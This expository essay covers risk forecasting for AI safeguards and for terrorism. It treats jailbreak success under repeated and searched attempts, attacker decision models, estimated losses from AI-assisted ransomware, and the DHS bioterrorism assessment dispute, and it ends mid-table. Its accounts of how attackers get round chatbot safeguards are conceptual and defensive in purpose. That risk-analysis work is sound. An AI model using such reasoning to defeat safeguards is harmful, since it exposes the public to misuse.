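The probability of a rare failure depends on the distribution of prompts as well as on the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They used several artificial distributions of prompts, and the probability for a given model varied substantially between them. They offer their figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They also point out that a program searching for failures can find where a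 model fails, but not how probable those failures were under the original distribution of prompts.

An attacker is in the position of such a program. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much difference a search makes when the system and the possible situations stay the same. They trained programs to keep a simulated human body standing. When trials started from random postures, the median program took 110,000 trials on average to fall once. When a search that had learned from the falls of earlier, clumsier versions chose the postures, it took 33. Both figures are correct, but neither would help predict how often the program falls when postures are chosen the other way.

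Uesato and colleagues also point out that someone who knows a system's weaknesses can make it fail most quickly by repeating the single worst input. In the earlier example, the worst request in 100,000 had an elicitation probability of 2%. If the line held for all requests, their average probability would be about 8 in a million. Someone who sent 100 random requests would then have a 0.08% chance of at least one failure, while an attacker who had found the worst request in 100,000 and sent it 100 times would have an 87% chance. The 2% forecast for that request would be accurate, but a prediction of the number of failures based on the average would be far too low.

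The effect of repeated attempts alone is still predictable. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast what share of a set of harmful requests would succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume each request has its own fixed chance of success and the attempts are independent. If the requests' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the share that has not yet succeeded falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

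For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 40% shrinks to about 16% by the thousandth attempt (40% × 10^(−0.4)), so the forecast is that 84% will succeed. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one kind of attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with a single attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order of danger.

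However, these forecasts apply to attackers who keep trying without learning anything. The curve can change when attackers learn. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that crafted inputs can make the remaining share fall exponentially with N instead of as a power of N, at least in weaker models.

A search may also lead to requests of a kind that the test never included. The user in the first section's example found a wording that worked about half the time. According to the line above, the worst request reaches 50% only after 100 billion requests, which would take nearly three million years at that example's rate of 100 attacks a day. An attacker who keeps changing whichever request comes closest to working does not have to wait for such a wording to turn up by chance.

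A developer also can't rule out this danger by checking that the test requests look like the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount. In their proof, they take one distribution and add a second kind of request that appears, on average, twice in every N requests. These requests are too rare to affect a comparison of the whole distributions, but they can be arbitrarily bad.

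A developer could instead include a search in the test. Angell and colleagues suggest that the tested requests could come from a particular attack program. The forecast would then cover attackers who use that program in the same way, but not those who switch to a better one.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during use. The company would track the highest elicitation probability so far, refit the line as new requests arrive, and estimate how much longer it could run the system at low risk. They expect this to be less vulnerable to distribution shifts than a forecast made before release. It should give some warning if attackers improve gradually, but much less if they improve in jumps. In the rewording experiment, the worst of 25 harmless variations raised one request's probability with Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%.

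## Modelling what attackers will choose

If changing the safeguards changes how often people attack, past requests are a poor guide to the number of future attacks. On the second view, forecasters should therefore model the decision to attack, so that they can recalculate how many people will attack whenever the safeguards change.

### How a stronger safeguard deters attackers

Suppose each potential attacker of the chatbot places a value V on success, with V equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and an attempt takes time and trouble worth 20 on the same scale. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile when p × V is greater than 20, so only people with a V above 20/p will try.

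When p is 0.5, these are the people with a V above 40, or 60% of potential attackers. Half of them succeed, which is 30% of the total. If the company then improves the safeguard so that p falls to 0.25, an attempt is worthwhile only for people with a V above 80. Now 20% try and 5% succeed. The success rate per attempt has halved, but the number of successful attacks has fallen to a sixth. A forecaster who expected 60% to keep trying would have predicted that 15% would succeed, three times the true figure.

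| Chance of success | What attackers believe it is | Cost of an attempt | Share who try | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 50% | 20 | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 5 | 80% | 20% |

Attackers decide whether to try based on how likely they think they are to succeed, so publishing a failure rate can change the number of failures. If they haven't noticed that the safeguard improved, 15% succeed, and telling them would cut this to 5%. But if they think the safeguard is stronger than it is, publishing the true figure would raise the share who succeed from 10% to 30%. In the bottom row, somebody shares a tool that cuts the cost of an attempt to 5, and four times as many people succeed as before, although the failure rate per attempt is still 25%.

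Real attackers vary more than a simple model assumes. Someone who enjoys beating safeguards may not mind the time it takes, and a stronger safeguard may even attract them. Others will give up on this chatbot and attack a different one, which helps the company but not the public. A modeller can include both kinds of people, but needs some idea of how common each kind is.

### From beliefs about attackers to a forecast

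A company won't know exactly what attackers value or what an attempt costs them. *Adversarial risk analysis*, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed in 2009, is a way to forecast an opponent's choices despite this uncertainty. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, apply it to employees who attack their own organisation. The calculation has four steps:

1. The defender writes down beliefs about the attacker as probability distributions. These cover how much the attacker values each outcome, what chance of success they expect from each attack and, if they can't see the defence, which defence they expect.
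2. A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions and finds the action that would suit that attacker best. Doing nothing is one of the options.
3. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is the forecast probability of that action.
4. The defender uses these probabilities to compare the available defences and chooses the one with the best expected result.

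In symbols, let u(a, s) be the value that a simulated attacker puts on taking action a and getting outcome s. Let p(s | d, a) be the probability that this attacker gives to the outcome when the defence is d. The attacker chooses the action with the highest value of

Σₛ u(a, s) × p(s | d, a).

If attackers can see the defence, the defender runs the simulation once for each defence. This gives π(a | d), the probability of each action under that defence. The defender then chooses the d with the highest value of

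Σₐ π(a | d) × Σₛ u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s | d, a),

where u_D and p_D are the defender's own values and probabilities.

Suppose the chatbot company thinks an attempt costs attackers either 10 or 30, with equal probability. With the old safeguard (p = 0.5), 80% of attackers try if the cost is 10 and 40% try if it is 30, so the forecast is 60%, the same as for a known cost of 20. With the new safeguard (p = 0.25), 60% try if the cost is 10 and nobody does if it is 30. The forecast is then 30%, compared with 20% for a known cost of 20, and the share expected to succeed is 7.5% instead of 5%. So a company that ignored its uncertainty and used the average cost of 20 would underestimate the risk with the new safeguard.

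If there are 1,000 potential attackers and each success does €10,000 of damage, the new safeguard reduces the expected damage from €3 million to €750,000, a saving of €2.25 million. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the saving would be only €1.5 million, so a safeguard that costs €2 million is worth buying only because it deters people. The €750,000 figure comes from a forecast of 75 successes, which is an average. If all attackers face the same cost, the company will see either about 150 successes or none.

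An attacker's possible actions can include searching for a new way past the safeguard. To model this, the company needs to estimate the chance that a search succeeds, and past searches may be a poor guide. It doesn't need to know which wording the attacker will find, as it would to write a test.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) separate three kinds of uncertainty about an opponent. For the chatbot, the first is whether a given attempt will work, which the company can estimate from tests. The second is what attackers want, what they know and what resources they have. The third is how attackers decide. Some may weigh the pros and cons, others may copy what they saw online, and a few may try to predict the company's next move.

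Strategists call this last habit *level-k thinking*. A level-0 attacker ignores the company's reasoning. A level-1 attacker chooses the best response to a company that ignores the attackers' reasoning, a level-2 attacker responds to a level-1 company, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A company could therefore simulate only a mixture of the lower levels. Even so, Banks and colleagues call the probability of each attack the hardest input to obtain. Analysts have established methods for estimating the consequences of an attack.

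A defence can also change what people want. Joshi and colleagues note that measures against disloyal employees can make loyal ones feel distrusted. Employees may then ignore security rules, which makes an attack more likely to succeed. The organisation's response also matters, because an unidentified insider can attack again. Joshi and colleagues therefore model three moves: the organisation sets up its defences, the insider attacks, and the organisation responds.

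### How the method differs from game theory

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the standard version, all the players know each other's aims and probabilities, and know that the others know them, an assumption called *common knowledge*. Later versions allow private information, but the players still share the same beliefs about how likely each type of opponent is. A company and an anonymous attacker don't share such beliefs, and each has good reason to hide what it knows.

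Adversarial risk analysis is done from only one side's point of view, so the defender can use whatever beliefs it has. It also requires estimating fewer probability distributions. Joshi and colleagues count n − 1 for a simple game with n players, compared with n × (n − 1) when every player's beliefs about every other player matter. With five players, that is 4 instead of 20.

Banks and colleagues add that defences chosen using game theory tend to be expensive, because the theory assumes a ruthless and perfectly logical opponent. A game can also have several equilibria, with no clear way to tell which one the players will reach. They concede that none of these objections is decisive, and that their own method can be just as complicated.

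Without common knowledge, though, the forecast depends heavily on the defender's beliefs. Suppose the company believes that attackers value success at up to 100, but the values actually range up to 200. If an attempt costs 20, 60% of attackers would still try to get past the new safeguard and 15% of all attackers would succeed, three times what the company expected. The company could notice the extra attempts and revise its beliefs, but only after some had succeeded.

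### Estimating losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

Criminals can also use an AI system to attack somebody else. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and their colleagues published two papers on estimating the resulting harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected annual loss is

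number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

The researchers first estimate the loss without AI and then ask how much AI would change each factor. One of their scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals lock and steal a company's data and demand payment. For attacks by groups of about ten skilled criminals on small and medium-sized companies, their estimates without AI are:

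| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The average ransom accounts for the roughly 70% of victims who don't pay. Nine steps of the attack can fail, and the most likely estimates of their chances of success range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

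Varying only the first two rows, the number of groups and the number of attempts, would change the loss from about $4 million a year with both at their low values to about $1 billion a year with both at their high values.

The most likely values are also partly guesswork. The researchers estimate that there are ten groups by starting from an assumed 700 participants in ransomware schemes, some of them groups and some individuals, and applying rough fractions for size, target and method. For the number of attempts, they make three calculations, which give 150, 350 and 400, and choose 200. They get 350 by dividing the number of past successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using their own rate of 6.4% would have given about 550, so an error in the success rate can also affect the estimated number of attempts.

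A check against recorded ransom payments is more encouraging. If every participant in such schemes earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. However, the $600 million figure depends on the researchers' own guess about the number of criminals, and the check leaves out recovery costs, which are larger than ransoms.

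### Adding AI to the model

The chance that an attack gets through all its steps depends on how the steps are related. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the others pass each step 10% of the time. Overall, attackers pass each step half the time, but those who pass the first step are mostly skilled, so 82% of them also pass the second. The chance of passing both is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the chance that attackers pass each step given that they passed the previous one.

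The researchers connect these chances to AI with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers take five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve and that criminals have full access to that AI. The experts then estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance of passing each step. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again.

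The researchers combine the answers in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the values of the quantities that point to it. Here, the benchmark scores point to the factors in the loss formula. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. The results form a distribution of possible losses that reflects both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

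This takes a lot of work. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different security experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The two scenarios with lower losses were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder or mislead such skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so some of the apparent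 fall may have nothing to do with AI.

For the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only about 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, the result is 97% too low.

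The human experts also disagreed with each other, and those whose estimates were far from the group's average didn't always give wider ranges. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored the starting figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and present the results as a starting point for criticism.

Attackers' choices enter this model only through the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues ask experts how many groups will attack, whereas adversarial risk analysts would ask what the groups want and calculate the number from that. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers and that they don't model this link. An expert may consider it when estimating the number of attackers for a given AI, but the network doesn't adjust that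 number if somebody later changes the chance of success.

This matters most for safeguards. The researchers assume that criminals can get past an AI's safeguards, and suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance of getting past them. Halving that chance would then halve the expected loss, but in the example at the start of this section, halving it reduced successes to a sixth. The researchers also leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt, because they expect attackers to start using AI before potential victims do. If that expectation is wrong, the estimated losses are too high.

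Other omissions could make the estimates too low. The experts gave ranges for average losses, which are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, and the nine scenarios don't include entirely new kinds of attack.

### Probability bands instead of exact numbers

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is an older engineering method that gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. For a power grid, they can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and circuit breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in new ways, and its developers keep changing it.

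Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, so that others can see which estimates to revise if an assumption turns out to be false. As Murray and colleagues summarize it, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three factors:

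P(ability exists) × P(misuse | ability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Suppose the ability certainly exists, the chance that somebody misuses it in a given year is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that the misuse causes serious harm is between 0.1% and 1%. The annual probability of serious harm is then between 0.001% and 0.1%. This range is precise enough to rank the scenario well below one with a 10% probability, but not to show whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth the money. Even the sixfold drop in the earlier example could fall within a single band.

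Assessors who use bands also have to consider attackers' choices. A stronger safeguard lowers the chance that misuse leads to harm, but it may also discourage people from attempting misuse. An assessor who updates only the chance that misuse leads to harm will underestimate the safeguard's benefit.

### How well people forecast adversaries

All these methods rely on judgements about what attackers will do. Some critics, including Brown and Cox, doubt that such judgements can yield meaningful probabilities, and estimates of bioterrorism risk have raised similar doubts. There is better evidence for the general practice of splitting a forecast into parts. Tetlock and Gardner consider it a key reason for the success of their "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. A 2006 review by Armstrong identified the kinds of question for which splitting had improved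 accuracy.

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested the idea on other people's strategic decisions. In April 2019, they asked 96 participants how likely it was that, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Participants earned more for better forecasts. For each question, they also estimated how likely the decision maker was to succeed and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act.

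These two estimates imply a forecast. If a participant thinks May has a 60% chance of winning and would call an election at anything above 40%, they should expect an election. If they are unsure of both numbers, the probability that May acts is

Φ((c − b)/σ),

where c is the estimated chance of success, b is the lowest acceptable chance, σ is the standard deviation of the participant's error in the difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published formula has σ² instead of σ, which is a slip. With a σ of 20 percentage points, the probability of an election is 84%. With a σ of 40 points, it is 69%.

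About 70% of the participants' direct forecasts fell on the side of 50% that their other two answers implied, compared with around half if the answers were unrelated. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves on at least one of the three questions. When the researchers asked for the direct forecasts again, participants corrected only about 13% of the inconsistent ones. So people don't reliably work out what their own beliefs imply about an opponent, even after stating those beliefs, and a computer that does this for them could be useful.

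Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Gomez and colleagues also scored the forecasts after the 30 days, but three outcomes are too few to show how well anyone predicts adversaries. The participants knew more about May, Coca-Cola and Nadal than a company knows about anonymous attackers, who may be trying to mislead it.

Murray and colleagues asked one of their expert reviewers to comment on 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts notice bad numbers, although a person can recognize an implausible estimate without being able to produce an accurate one. The researchers also compared human and simulated experts, but they acknowledge that the two groups could agree and both be wrong.

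The main defence of these models is that people can correct explicit numbers. A report that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and no increase appears, the modellers know they have to revise it. Before any results come in, critics can also change an assumption they reject and calculate how much it matters. For example, anyone who thinks there are 20 ransomware groups instead of ten can double the estimated loss.

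That works best for large errors. The researchers used a survey by the security company Sophos, in which the average ransom payment rose from $1.5 million to $3.9 million in one year. An AI-driven doubling of losses would be hard to distinguish from such swings. It is also hard to tell which factor in a model was wrong, because failed attacks mostly go unrecorded, and AI systems and criminals' methods change at the same time.

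Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for experiments that compare how well people carry out tasks with and without AI. These experiments could test the estimated chances of success, but they can't show how many criminals would choose to try a task, because the volunteers try it only when researchers ask them to.

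## The case that an attacker's choice has no single probability

On the third view, a defender may be unable to determine a single correct probability for an attacker's choice, because the choice depends on what the attacker knows, and the attacker may know things the defender doesn't. The fullest version of this argument comes from a 2006–2011 dispute over how the United States government assessed the risk of bioterrorism.

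### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and was meant to guide spending on defence. The contractor, Battelle, used an *event tree*, a diagram borrowed from nuclear safety that branches at each step of a possible accident or, in this case, attack.

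Briefing slides that DHS (2008) later released list 17 steps, from the type of group that starts an attack to whether anyone detects it. Some steps, such as the choice of target, were the attackers' decisions. Experts estimated how likely each branch was, and Battelle gave every estimate a range to reflect the uncertainty. For the choice of agent, it combined intelligence analysts' rough ranking with its own scores for the agents' properties. For each path through the tree, it then multiplied the probabilities together and by the expected harm, and it added up the results for each agent. One agent had more than 35 million paths. The final figures were shares of the total risk, so they showed which agents were riskier but not how large any risk was.

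At the department's request, a National Research Council committee of scientists reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its more basic objection was that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if they were forecasting storms. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Because terrorists keep adjusting their plans to exploit weaknesses, the committee wanted analysts to calculate terrorists' choices from their aims and the defences they can see. It also believed that a first attack would change every assumption in the assessment, so the assessment would not apply to a second. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

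The committee still considered probability itself well suited to the task. Its proposals were close to the second view, and one of its members, the statistician David Banks, later helped develop adversarial risk analysis.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five of the members used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to illustrate the problem. They argued that experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant.

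This argument is incomplete. Estimates go wrong when they spread the probability over many paths even though attackers can tell which one does the most harm. A small probability for each path is not a mistake in itself, because there may be millions of paths to add up. Suppose an attack involves ten choices with two options each, which makes 1,024 paths. One path causes €1 billion of damage and each of the others causes €1 million. If experts give every option a 50% chance, the expected damage is about €2 million. An attacker who knows which path is worst will take it and cause about 500 times as much.

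In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that real terrorists don't know which path is worst. A biological attack has many complicated steps, and even the government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences. The relevant quantity is the harm attackers expect to do, and the department had no data on that. It also said intelligence analysts already took terrorists' aims and cleverness into account when they estimated probabilities. DHS admitted one error in the mathematics but said it had not affected the results.

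The department also commissioned a poll of seven outside experts on event trees and similar methods. Five agreed the methods were useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and two had reservations about using them alone. The poll is weak evidence for the 2006 assessment because DHS asked only about the methods in general, and some of the experts may not have been familiar with the assessment.

In the example with 1,024 paths, the expected damage is €2 million if attackers can't tell the paths apart and €1 billion if they can. So the two sides could agree about every path and still disagree about the risk by a factor of up to 500, depending on how much they think attackers know.

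### Is a terrorist like an earthquake?

Several people who had worked on the department's side then published a fuller defence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, define the risk of an attack as

P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of the attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C is the harm it would then cause. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, based on what somebody knows. A seismologist's forecast depends on what seismologists know about a fault, and an analyst's forecast depends on the available intelligence. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between the two. When the government adds a new defence, analysts should revise their probabilities, as they would after any other news.

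They also point out that analysts who avoid numbers can hide disagreements, even from themselves. In 1951, American intelligence officers called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". State Department officials took this to mean much less than the 65% that Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, had in mind. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording for their own estimates, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

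This is a good argument for stating beliefs as probabilities, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. Ezell and colleagues concede that the probability of an attack is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. They also say it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans. They therefore suggest that analysts present revised probabilities alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. A decision maker would then have two sets of probabilities, which is a step towards the third view.

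### When attackers can read the ranking

Gerald Brown, another member of the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered them in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown and Cox argue that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, and that the defender's knowledge may be a poor guide to that probability.

In the simplest examples, the attacker has read the defender's assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, and so chooses the third. If the experts notice this and move the third attack to the top, the attacker will choose whichever one is now third. The ranking is self-defeating, because the attacker never chooses the attack ranked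 most likely.

Now suppose the attacker has no idea which attack would work and trusts the experts' ranking. The attacker picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so the ranking is self-fulfilling whatever its order. Brown and Cox note that a random number generator would predict the attack just as well as the experts.

If the defender publishes nothing, neither problem arises. A forecaster can also look for a public forecast that will still be right after people react to it, as supporters of the fourth view try to do. But in another example from Brown and Cox, the attacker doesn't need to see the assessment.

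### Two targets

An attacker can strike either A or B and cares only about succeeding. The attacker and the defender both know that an attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill one million people. The defender can afford either to protect one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or to split the budget between the two, which would reduce the deaths at either target to 200,000.

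If the attacker learns nothing more, B is the better choice, so the probability of an attack on B is 100%. The defender should protect B heavily. The expected number of deaths is then 60% of 100,000, or 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, where the chance of success is still 30%. Protecting B heavily saves 900,000 lives whenever the attacker chooses B, so on average it saves

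0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives.

Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack, so on average it saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although the defender knows no more about either target than before.

In the third case, the attacker can research both targets and prefers A if both attacks would work. The probability of an attack on A is then 30%, and the probability of one on B is 70% × 60%, or 42%. In the remaining 28% of cases, the attacker finds that neither would work and stays at home. The expected deaths in all three cases are:

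| | No research | Research on B | Research on both | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of an attack on A is therefore 0%, 40% or 30%, depending on what the attacker can find out. (At one point the article gives 100% instead of 0%, which is a misprint.)

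The attacker's research also changes the chance that an attack succeeds. When the attacker can research B, every attack on B works. An analyst who correctly forecast a 60% chance of an attack on B, but still assumed that 60% of such attacks succeed, would put the chance of a successful attack on B at 36% when it is 60%.

Research makes no difference if it can't change which target the attacker chooses. In a variation by Brown and Cox, research moves the chance of success to either 40% or 80% for B and either 25% or 35% for A. B is always the better choice, so the defender should protect B as before.

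Brown and Cox also claim that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both targets, because some attacks then never happen. This is inconsistent with their own numbers. Without any defences, expected deaths rise from 600,000 if the attacker does no research to 720,000 if the attacker researches both targets, because there are fewer attacks but all of them succeed.

### Choosing a defence without one probability

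A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out has three possible assignments of attack probabilities. Together they form an *uncertainty set*, the assignments that the evidence does not rule out. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest, a rule known as *minimax*. In the table, that defence is splitting the budget, with a worst expected loss of 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for protecting B and 612,000 for protecting A.

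Splitting the budget is cautious, but if the attacker can't do any research, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B. A defender who considers that case likely might reasonably prefer to protect B. Suppose the defender assigns probability q to the attacker being able to research B, and the remaining probability to no research. The expected deaths are 60,000 + 120,000q if the defender protects B and 120,000 + 24,000q if the defender splits the budget, so splitting is better only if q is above 62.5%. With q at 50%, the defender again has a single probability of an attack on A, 20%, and should protect B.

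Ezell and colleagues could therefore reply that analysts only need to estimate q. Brown and Cox doubt that analysts can. Their second article that year, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), argues that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. This is too strong as a general rule, because in the two-target example Brown and Cox themselves calculate the 40% chance of an attack on A without knowing what the attacker's research will reveal. They need to know only that the attacker can do the research and how likely each result is.

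Whether experts can supply even that much is an empirical question. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting, in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing. The superforecasters in Tetlock's later work did much better, but mostly on questions where nobody was trying to outwit them. Brown and Cox also quote an evaluation of a military programme for predicting international crises. Simple models based on the recent past came close to the programme's target of 80% accuracy, but they failed to predict every start and end of a conflict.

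The minimax rule avoids estimating q, but what it recommends depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set. Suppose the defender adds a fourth case, in which the attacker finds a third, unprotected target and is sure to kill a million people there. The worst result is then a million deaths whatever the defender does about A and B, so the rule gives no reason to prefer any of the three defences. An AI company has the same problem if it takes seriously the possibility of an undiscovered way past all its safeguards. It needs grounds for leaving cases out or giving them less weight, and those grounds are hard to distinguish from a judgement of probability.

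A defence can also do well under several assumptions about the attacker. A chapter of the council's review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, includes a model in which attackers see the defences and then do as much damage as they can. For the two targets without any research, the model gives 300,000 expected deaths if the defender protects B, 600,000 if the defender protects A and 120,000 if the defence is split. Splitting is therefore best against this attacker too. The committee calls the model "very conservative" but considers that good management.

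Brown and Cox say that a defender can model what attackers may learn in future, for example with decision trees, and that it is a mistake to leave this out. Their dispute with the second view is therefore narrower than it first appears. Adversarial risk analysts would put a probability on each thing the attacker might be able to find out and average over them, whereas Brown and Cox would average only where they have evidence and prepare for the worst elsewhere. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) describes another method, which represents the defender's limited knowledge as a probability distribution over the attacker's decisions without assuming that attackers choose what is best for them.

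### Attackers who can test an AI system

Research is much easier for someone attacking a chatbot than for a terrorist, because the chatbot's attacker can send a request and see within seconds whether the safeguard stops it. If the developer has released the model for download, the attacker can do this on their own computer, where the developer can't see it. This weakens the department's best objection, that attackers don't know which of their options would work. The objection still has some force, because a person who gets dangerous information out of a chatbot may be unable to tell whether the information is correct.

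Attackers' private testing makes a company's own tests harder to interpret. Suppose a company finds that 60% of the wordings in some class get past its safeguard. Attackers who try their wordings in private first will use only the ones that work, so the success rate on the company's service could be close to 100%. Attackers can also wait, as in another example from Brown and Cox, where an attacker strikes only on days when the chance of success is high enough. If that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% on a given day, an attacker who waits for at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time. An attacker might also wait for a new model, hoping its safeguards have gaps.

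Published safety figures can have the same effects as the experts' rankings. If a developer reports which kinds of request its safeguard handles worst, some attackers will try those first, while others will assume the developer is already fixing them and try other kinds.

However, bioterrorism is so rare that the department's experts had almost no attacks to count, whereas the chatbot in the earlier examples receives about 100 attempts a day. The company can log these attempts and use the log to rule out parts of an uncertainty set. If many attackers faced the choice between A and B and could research B, about 40% of them would attack A. The chance that ten independent attackers would all choose B is then only 0.6%, so a defender who saw this could be fairly sure that they had not done the research. If about 40% did attack A, the defender could check whether those attacks succeeded 30% of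 the time, as they would if the attackers had researched only B, or every time, as they would if the attackers had researched both.

This works only if the attackers choose separately, since ten people copying one post provide little more evidence than one person. The log also omits private tests and any attack that the company fails to recognize. And it shows how attackers behaved under the old safeguards, which may be misleading about the new ones. Brown and Cox show how badly this can go with invented figures for two types of attack, here called X and Y:

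| | Successful attacks of type X | Successful attacks of type Y |
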